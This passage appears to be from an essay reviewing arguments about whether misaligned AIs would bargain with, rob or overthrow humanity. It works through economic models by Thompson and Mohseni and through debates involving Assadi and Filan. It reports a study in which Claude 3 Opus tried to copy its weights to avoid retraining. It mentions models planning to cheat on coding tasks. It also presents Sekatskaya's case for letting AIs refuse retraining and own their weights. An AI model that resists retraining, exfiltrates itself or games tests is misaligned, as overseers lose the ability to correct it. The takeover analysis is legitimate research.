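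In this example humans have the motive to attack, because the AIs gain by waiting. Goldstein notes that AIs may expect such an attack and strike first. Fearon found that rational parties can often reach a bargain when power shifts gradually, so sudden jumps are more dangerous. Goldstein expects some sudden jumps in AI progress. He also points out that the most obvious compromises are hard to bargain over because they would themselves shift power. Accepting an off switch would make an AI weaker, and winning the right to improve itself would make it stronger.

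A war between humans and AIs might be hard to limit once it began. Human armies can agree to spare civilians and cities because each side has some of its own to protect. AIs may have no civilians, and their data centers may be in human cities. Goldstein's remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on how fast those capabilities grow, trade, and a territory for AIs, perhaps in Antarctica, so that the two sides would have a border to respect.

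Barnett himself cites Fearon against Byrnes. He sees no good reason to expect that uncertainty about strength, commitment problems or goods that cannot be divided will cause war between humans and AIs. The same dispute came up in a forum discussion of Dung's *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, which predicts humanity's permanent disempowerment by 2100. One participant pointed out that economic models usually assume strangers care nothing for one another and still do not predict constant war. Another asked how humans who had agreed to peace could know that the AIs would not dispossess them once the AIs were stronger. Barnett's side has no complete answer. Humans might keep some means of destroying resources if the AIs broke their word, but it would have to keep working as the AIs got better at disabling it.

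Goldstein considers only AIs roughly as powerful as humanity, because war does less harm to the stronger side as the gap in power widens. Much stronger AIs may therefore avoid few losses by bargaining instead of fighting. Peace between strong and weak today may also be a poor guide to how AIs would treat humans. *AGI and war*, a forum reply to the economist Garett Jones, points out that people are still most of what a conqueror could win, and Patel had made the same point to Shulman about colonizers. Advanced AI could end the protection this gives the weak.

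### One economy or two

Erdil and Besiroglu defended a position close to Barnett's when they spoke to Patel in 2025. Patel asked when AIs would have enough robots and physical power to overthrow a government. Erdil questioned whether there would be a separate AI economy. Besiroglu said it would be much more efficient for AIs to use existing markets and supply chains than to "set up shop on some island." Erdil thought people who imagine a separate economy usually expect AIs to improve their own software extremely fast, which he did not expect. If AI research speeds up more than he expected, this part of the argument weakens.

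Patel returned to the conquistadors and the East India Company, which took over even though they depended on local workers. Erdil accepted that AIs would eventually be powerful enough to do the same if they all decided to, but he said that being able to take over doesn't mean they would, just as the United States could easily invade Guatemala and doesn't. He argued that AIs would develop within rules that help everyone coordinate, and would lose something by breaking them. If they already received almost all the income in the economy, they would gain little by taking the rest from humans.

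Patel replied that the East India Company could also have gone on trading with the Mughals. Erdil agreed that it had begun that way and did not pursue the comparison. He asked why AIs would act as a class, since young people do not band together against the old. Patel answered that AIs are copies of one another and can deal with each other more easily than with humans. He added that rivalry among conquerors may not help the conquered, since Cortés fought off a Spanish force sent to arrest him and still defeated the Aztecs.

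Erdil ultimately relied most on the behavior of existing AIs, which made it hard for him to imagine them seizing power. Patel mentioned research in which models planned in their written reasoning to cheat on coding tasks, and Erdil compared them to students who find the answer key on the back of a test. His strongest reason for optimism was that AIs may not be badly misaligned, which doesn't address whether misaligned AIs would take over or trade.

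### A comfortable retirement

Barnett forecasts that humans will become economically obsolete without being killed, and that AIs and people who have enhanced their minds will hold most of the wealth and political influence. He expects people without such enhancements to live on dividends, sales of assets, welfare payments, charity and a few jobs in which customers prefer a human. He objects to AIs taking power by force but thinks a peaceful and voluntary transfer would probably be good, or at least neutral.

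A bargain backed by the threat of war might not provide such a retirement. *Agenda*, a proposal for making deals with misaligned AIs, describes an AI that has a 20% chance of taking over and offers to leave its developers 80% of the resources. It also describes an AI with a 99.9% chance, which by the same rule would leave humans 0.1%. If war would destroy 1% of the total, the second AI could do better by fighting than by leaving humans more than about 1.1%.

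A share that small might be enough in the vastly richer economy that Shulman expects, but it would be far too little at the start. At Bangladesh's population density, today's population would take up more than 4% of the world's land, before counting farms. An AI that wants to expand into space would also value Earth's resources most in those early years.

Byrnes extends this argument, saying that as humans become weaker, the best deal on offer gets worse, until AIs offer them a painless death if they do not resist. Both sides would still prefer that bargain to war. Barnett thinks that even extortion would leave humans better off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would add so much to the economy, though he acknowledged that he had not fully defended this. The bargaining model doesn't support this claim, since it guarantees each side only what it could get by fighting. Patel made the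 same objection to Besiroglu's prediction of a negotiated settlement, arguing that Qing China may have done better by making concessions to Britain than by fighting on, but would have been better off never meeting the British Empire.

Barnett has put the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5%, assuming that AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution arrives this century. Shulman's estimate of 20% to 25% covers any forcible takeover, including those that people survive, so the two men may disagree less than they appear to. Barnett supports faster AI development because he expects it to save billions of lives through medical progress, and he says this case depends largely on the risk being low.

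## Would AIs respect human property once they no longer need humans?

Barnett expects most people to eventually live on dividends, asset sales and welfare payments. That works only if AIs keep respecting human ownership after human work has lost its value. They might do so because they still want something humans produce, or because secure property is useful to them too.

### What humans could still sell

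Comparative advantage is a standard economic reason for thinking that a weaker party will always have something to offer. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can design 100 machine parts or clean 10 rooms, while a human can design one part or clean one room. To clean a room, the AI gives up designing 10 parts, while the human gives up designing only one. If the AI instead gives the human five parts for each room cleaned, the AI gains five parts per room, and the human gets five parts for an hour's work instead of one.

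The economics writer Noah Smith argued in 2024 that most people might therefore keep well-paid jobs, because the total amount of AI will be limited. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, points to an exception that Smith allowed. If energy can be turned into computing power, starving humans in order to run more AI could be profitable.

The example above compares trading with not trading and assumes that both sides keep what they own. Suppose the land and energy keeping the human alive could instead support machines that design 20 parts an hour. The AI would then gain five parts an hour by hiring the human, but 20 by taking the land. The human still has a comparative advantage in cleaning, but it no longer gives the AI a reason to leave the human's land alone.

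People who doubt that AIs would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. The researcher Katja Grace has answered, much as Barnett did about mosquitoes, that the obstacle is communication, and that ants could do useful jobs, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, if we could explain the offer. Guive Assadi used her example in a February 2026 interview with Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP, in episode 48.

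But communication is not enough if the stronger side can get the work done with fewer resources another way. Ants can reach places that our machines can't, but a very capable AI could probably build a machine to do any human job with fewer resources than a human uses. Horses understood instructions well enough to pull plows and carts, yet, as Mohseni notes, the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

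### Two cases for AI property rights

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, whose proposal for AI rights Barnett took up, argue that an AI with such rights could expect a series of profitable trades and would lose the later ones if it turned on its trading partners. As Assadi describes the proposal, the AIs would still want to hire people, for example to maintain data centers. Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable AIs from their argument, which, in a line Mohseni quotes, "may simply not need anything from humans." If Shulman is right about how fast robots could replace human manual labor, the argument might apply for only a few years.

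Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, where Barnett also works. He wants similar rights for AIs, including the right to refuse work and demand wages, but he does not assume that AIs will have any use for human labor. Humans could live entirely on what they own. He argues that AIs will own property too, and that robbing humans would make all property less secure. He would give these rights only to AIs that pursue fairly consistent goals across contexts, which he thinks the models of the time did not do.

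Filan asked why anyone would pay to build an AI that keeps its own wages. Assadi answered that developers could train it to hand most of them over, or the law could give its maker a stake in its earnings. If developers can't align an AI well enough to recover their costs, they have less reason to build it, which Assadi regards as an advantage. Filan objected that if developers can make AIs hand over their wages, they hardly need property rights to keep humans safe. Assadi expects the first AIs to be easy to align but thinks later generations may drift away from their makers' values, and that property rights would protect humans after that.

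### The fear of being next

Assadi gives the example of Alaska, where property is worth something like a trillion dollars in total. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution and divide that property among themselves. He thinks they don't because everyone would then worry that their own property might be next, and would have less reason to work and invest.

His historical evidence is war communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all of Russia's land and factories after 1917. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40%, and Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation can't explain the whole decline. Many of those who lost property or crops were running the factories and growing the grain. Humans living on dividends would produce nothing,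 so taking their shares would reduce output only if it frightened the AIs that do the work.

Assadi expects seizing human property to frighten AIs because they will differ in ability. He imagines weak A AIs, stronger B AIs and still stronger C AIs, all more capable than humans. If the others seize human property, the A AIs will see that they are now the weakest group.

Filan thinks the A AIs could reasonably feel safe, because there is an obvious line between those who do some useful work and those who do none, and only humans would do none. Assadi replies that the A AIs will one day be obsolete too. They will then be living on their savings, as humans are, in a society that has already decided it may rob those who do no useful work. An AI that expects newer models to replace it should therefore oppose setting that precedent.

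The more an AI stands to gain relative to what it already owns, the less it should fear the precedent of taking human property. Suppose an AI owns property worth 100 and would receive another 5 from a division of human wealth. It should refuse to take part if doing so adds more than about a 5% chance that it later loses everything. But if humans own nearly everything, the AI might own 10 and stand to gain 90, and it would accept a risk of almost 90%. Assadi's argument is therefore weakest early on, when humans own the most relative to AIs. Salib and Goldstein's argument is strongest in that period, because AIs may still need human workers or fear human governments.

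Some AIs might never expect to become obsolete. Filan imagines that they make up 60% of the workforce and weaker AIs make up the other 40%. Assadi thinks the strongest might still respect property for fear of a "general strike," in which the weaker AIs refuse to work at their old wages. Filan points out that the strongest could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which human conquerors can't do. Assadi answers that the weaker AIs could destroy those computers first, and that the economy may always need small, cheap models for repetitive jobs. Filan expects owners to protect valuable computers better, and both treat the question as open.

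### New kinds of cooperation

Humans keep property secure through institutions that no other animal can understand. Filan suspects that AIs will invent institutions equally far beyond human understanding, and that they could use these to protect one another's property without protecting ours. For example, they might accurately simulate a possible partner to see whether it would cheat.

Assadi replies that a man selling ice cream on a beach doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure or software, yet Amazon doesn't take his cart. People can take part in simpler forms of trade without understanding the advanced ones, as long as both grew out of the same property system. He adds that there may be no such leap in cooperation, that any AIs unable to make it would share humans' fears, and that humans might enhance themselves enough to keep up. But police and courts that Amazon doesn't control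 also protect the ice cream seller. Humans would need an equally independent enforcer, but in Assadi's future AIs hold most of the wealth.

Filan also asks why the fear of being treated the same way hasn't made people kinder to animals. Someone who worries about how AIs will treat humans could set a better example by not eating pigs, but Filan believes that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat. Assadi says that most people have never thought about the precedent, whereas AIs will know that more capable AIs are coming. He also says that humans who kill pigs aren't breaking any norm that pigs observe.

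Tasmania is the historical case that worries Assadi most. Rising seas cut its people off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago, and their small population gradually lost many technologies. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had no government that could negotiate for them. Settlers killed many of them, and the authorities removed survivors to an island, where many more died. Assadi says the gap in capability was exceptionally large and the two peoples had never shared a property system. Filan expects the gap between humans and AIs to become just as large eventually. Assadi agrees, but he expects humans and AIs to have shared a property system for a long time by then.

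The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi, because they had adopted modern farming and a government like that of the United States. President Andrew Jackson's government still broke its agreements and took their land. Assadi considers this irrational, since it taught tribes farther west not to trust the United States. If so, a shared system protects people only from those who judge such consequences correctly. The United States also went on to take most of the western land despite any such distrust.

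Filan worries that one theft could start a chain reaction, since there is less reason to respect property once others have stopped. He suggests that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of trying to seize property. With 200 independent AIs, the chance that at least one tries is 63%. Assadi hopes that AIs would police one another to protect the system.

Assadi puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5% to 10% if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the remaining risk comes from a single AI, or a well-coordinated society of AIs, that quickly outgrows the rest of the economy and so doesn't need anyone else to trust that property is secure. Assadi accepts that his proposal can't solve this problem.

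### Letting AIs own themselves

In *Against Coercion*, the philosopher Sekatskaya (2026) argues that the main reason a superintelligent AI would take over is that humans can turn it off. She therefore proposes making deletion a crime and letting AIs own their weights (the numbers set by training that determine how a model behaves) and the computing resources they need.

Her evidence includes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. In one setting, the model tried to copy its weights elsewhere 35% to 80% of the time, compared with 0.5% when it had no information about a new training objective. In that experiment the model faced retraining, which an AI could also refuse if it owned its weights.

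Under the decision rule, these rights raise the value of peace for an AI that would otherwise expect to be deleted, so it has less need to attempt a takeover. But they also take away tools that humans could use against a dangerous AI, so an attempt might be more likely to succeed. Sekatskaya proposes extending rights gradually as both sides show that they can be trusted. She leaves open how to count AIs that can copy themselves, which matters a great deal if every copy has a claim to computing power.

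She gives several reasons for an AI to keep the agreement once it is secure. It may have come to share some human values, other AIs would have an interest in stopping it, and a war would disrupt the power grids and chip factories it runs on. She assumes AIs will keep depending on human society for this infrastructure. Without that dependence, the right to exist removes one motive for takeover but does not reduce an AI's wish for more resources.

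### A model in which theft destroys future income

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) models a superintelligent AI that wants paperclips and does not care about humans, who own the zinc it needs. Thompson then worsens the humans' position in the model in four steps.

At first, humans can punish theft, but they will do so only if they would lose less by punishing it than by letting it stand. If they would lose 10 from a theft and 4 from punishing it, the threat is credible, and the AI buys its zinc. If they would lose 15 from punishing it, the AI knows that it can steal safely.

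Next, the AI is too strong to punish, but humans can move some of their production to the territory of a rival AI that takes less. The local AI can seize everything now or take a smaller amount each year, which Thompson calls skimming. Let S be what it gets by seizing everything, T what it gets each year by skimming, and s what it gets each year after humans have fled. Let δ be the value it puts on a unit of zinc next year compared with one now. Skimming pays at least as well as seizing everything when

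δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 20, the AI will skim only if δ is at least 0.75. It will skim if it values next year's zinc at 90% of this year's, but take everything if it values next year's at 50%.

In the third step, humans cannot leave. The same inequality applies, because people who have lost everything produce less. A patient AI will therefore tax them but leave them enough to keep working. It never pays for zinc, because taxing is cheaper. Thompson compares the AI to a rational autocrat and accepts that the same reasoning describes a rational slave owner.

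Finally, the AI has only one chance to deal with humans, so it has no future tax income to protect. Humans can respond by producing only what they need to survive. Stealing then yields almost nothing, so an AI that wants more zinc has to pay for it in advance. If the zinc is worth 10 to the AI on delivery and ignoring humans is worth 6, the AI will pay as long as the wait reduces the zinc's value by no more than 40%.

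Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: humans can't impose credible sanctions, they have no exit, and the AI is myopic, meaning it cares too little about the future. He warns that developers who give AIs short-term goals to make them safer could make powerful ones more destructive. Carlsmith argues that an AI with a short horizon has less reason to seek power. Both could be right, since short-term goals may make a takeover less likely but worse if it happens.

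### A model in which AIs outgrow their need for humans

Mohseni sets a higher standard and asks when humans will be at least as well off as they were before AI. In the model, humans and the AI divide a fixed amount of resources. Humans need a certain share to match their earlier standard of living, and a second, possibly smaller share to keep supplying labor and maintaining institutions. If they get less than the second share, the AI's productivity falls to a fraction of its full level. This fraction measures the AI's independence, from 0 if it can do nothing without humans to 1 if it doesn't need them.

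Suppose humans need 20% of the resources to live as well as before, and an AI with all the resources and human help would produce 100. If its independence is 0.7, it can produce 70 alone. Giving humans 20% leaves it with 80, so both sides gain. At an independence of 0.9, it can produce 90 alone and would lose by making the same deal. In this example, the AI gains from the deal only if its independence is below 0.8. Making the AI ten times as capable doesn't change that limit by itself, because it multiplies what the AI gets with and without humans by the same amount.

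Even below the limit, humans may not get their 20%. If 5% is enough to keep them working, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power will offer only that, unless humans could do better by refusing. Competition among AIs for human partners would raise the offer, but never above what human help is worth. Comparative advantage isn't enough to secure the share either, because it implies only that humans add something, and what they add has to be worth more than the share they need. Rival groups of workers who can replace one another will also bid down the price of their work.

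Humans also have bargaining power if they can do damage. If a fully independent AI can produce 100 units of output and humans could destroy 25, the AI would rather give them 20% than fight. If its output grows to 1,000 and humans can still destroy only 25, it would rather fight than give up 200. Economic growth may also reduce the share of output humans need, perhaps to far below 20%. Mohseni accepts this but replies that needing only a small share doesn't give an indifferent AI a reason to support humans, and that people will always need some land, food and energy.

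Once humans have lost both kinds of bargaining power, their standard of living depends on how much the AI cares about them. If the AI must give up 10 units of its own goal to provide one unit of human welfare, it will do so only if human welfare has more than 91% of the weight in its decisions. If it must give up 100 units, the weight has to be more than 99%. For an AI with satiable goals, the sacrifice stops growing, and so does the weight required.

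Mohseni also considers whether caring AIs would survive competition. If AIs multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, those that give humans 5% will multiply more slowly than those that give nothing, unless the expected penalty for giving nothing is at least 5%. For example, if other AIs act as the police, catch half of the offenders when all the police are caring AIs, and take 20% of an offender's resources, the expected penalty is 10%, which is enough. But if uncaring AIs don't report one another, the expected penalty falls below 5% once they make up more than half of the population, and they will then displace the caring ones. Assadi's hope that AIs will police one another therefore depends on most of them wanting to from the start.

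### Where the two models part

Thompson assumes that the AI will keep wanting what humans continue to produce. He argues from comparative advantage that a superintelligence would have better uses for its computing power than making zinc. Mohseni assumes that AIs will stop depending on human production as they grow more capable.

In Thompson's example, the AI gets 40 a year from taxing humans but only 20 a year after robbing them, because they then produce so little. If it could run the seized mines itself and get 60 a year, then by Thompson's own inequality it would be better off robbing them, however patient it was. Humans could not deter it by threatening to withhold future work, since the mines already exist.

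Thompson discusses a self-sufficient AI only briefly. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, and that humans could pay it to limit any harm it did to them. But an AI that doesn't need human products may still want land and energy, and humans can pay it only with something it wants. Mohseni agrees that humans would lose nothing if an independent AI had no use for their resources, but that is unlikely for AIs with insatiable goals.

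Assadi relies on AIs fearing that if they help rob humans, they may be robbed in turn. Neither model includes this fear. In Mohseni's terms, it would be a cost of conflict that other AIs impose. Unlike the damage humans could do, it might grow with the AI economy, because AIs would have more property to lose. It would protect humans only if AIs couldn't agree on a rule that secures their own property but not ours.
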